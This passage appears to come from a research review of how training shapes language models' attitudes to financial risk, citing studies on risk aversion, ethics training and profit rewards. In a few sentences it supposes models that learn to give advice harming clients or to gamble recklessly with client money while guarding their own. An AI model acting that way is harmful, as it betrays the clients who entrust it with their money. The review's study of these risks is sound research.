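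Such a model has learned to give advice that harms its clients, which is different from learning to like risk. Dhoot's risk-seeking description separated the two by ruling out theft and deception. A developer who trained an agent to trade boldly might not separate them, especially if the training examples included reckless use of other people's money.

How a model learns a risk attitude may also affect how widely that attitude generalizes. In the study by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o described itself as risk averse after training only on examples of choices. But when Dhoot and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B on worked answers with ties, it chose cautiously in 89% of the main gambles yet agreed with risk-averse statements about itself only 53% of the time, about the same as before training. Character training raised that agreement to at least 93%. The worked answers may have taught the model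 a calculation without changing how it described itself.

Conversely, ethical training can change a model's attitudes about money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk averse. A 10% higher ethics score went with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. Ge and colleagues found no such systematic effect across the training stages of Olmo 3, so the result may depend on what the ethical training contains.

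### What later training on profit might do

No one appears to have trained a model to be risk averse and then trained it to make money. The nearest evidence comes from *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), which found that the safety training of agents using software tools in simulated tasks persisted when later training rewarded helpfulness. This may not hold for profit training, because being helpful rarely requires an agent to act unsafely, whereas a reward for expected profit favours larger stakes on every bet with positive expected profit.

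A model that almost always stakes $20 might still stay cautious for a while, because the training algorithm would have few large winning bets to reinforce. But once the model tried larger stakes, a run of lucky wins could quickly undo its caution.

The model might also learn to take large risks with a client's money while remaining careful with its own. Researchers could test this by training copies of Dhoot's Gemma models on betting tasks, rewarding some for expected profit and others for log wealth. They would then need to measure both how much each copy bets for a client and which gambles it accepts for itself.

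These experiments also used hypothetical gambles. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying models real money during training and letting them decide how to spend it, subject to safety checks. They also describe a way to add such payments to any ordinary reinforcement learning task, which could include trading. A developer could then reward a model for profit while paying it on terms that encourage caution with its own resources, but it is unknown whether the model would learn both behaviors.
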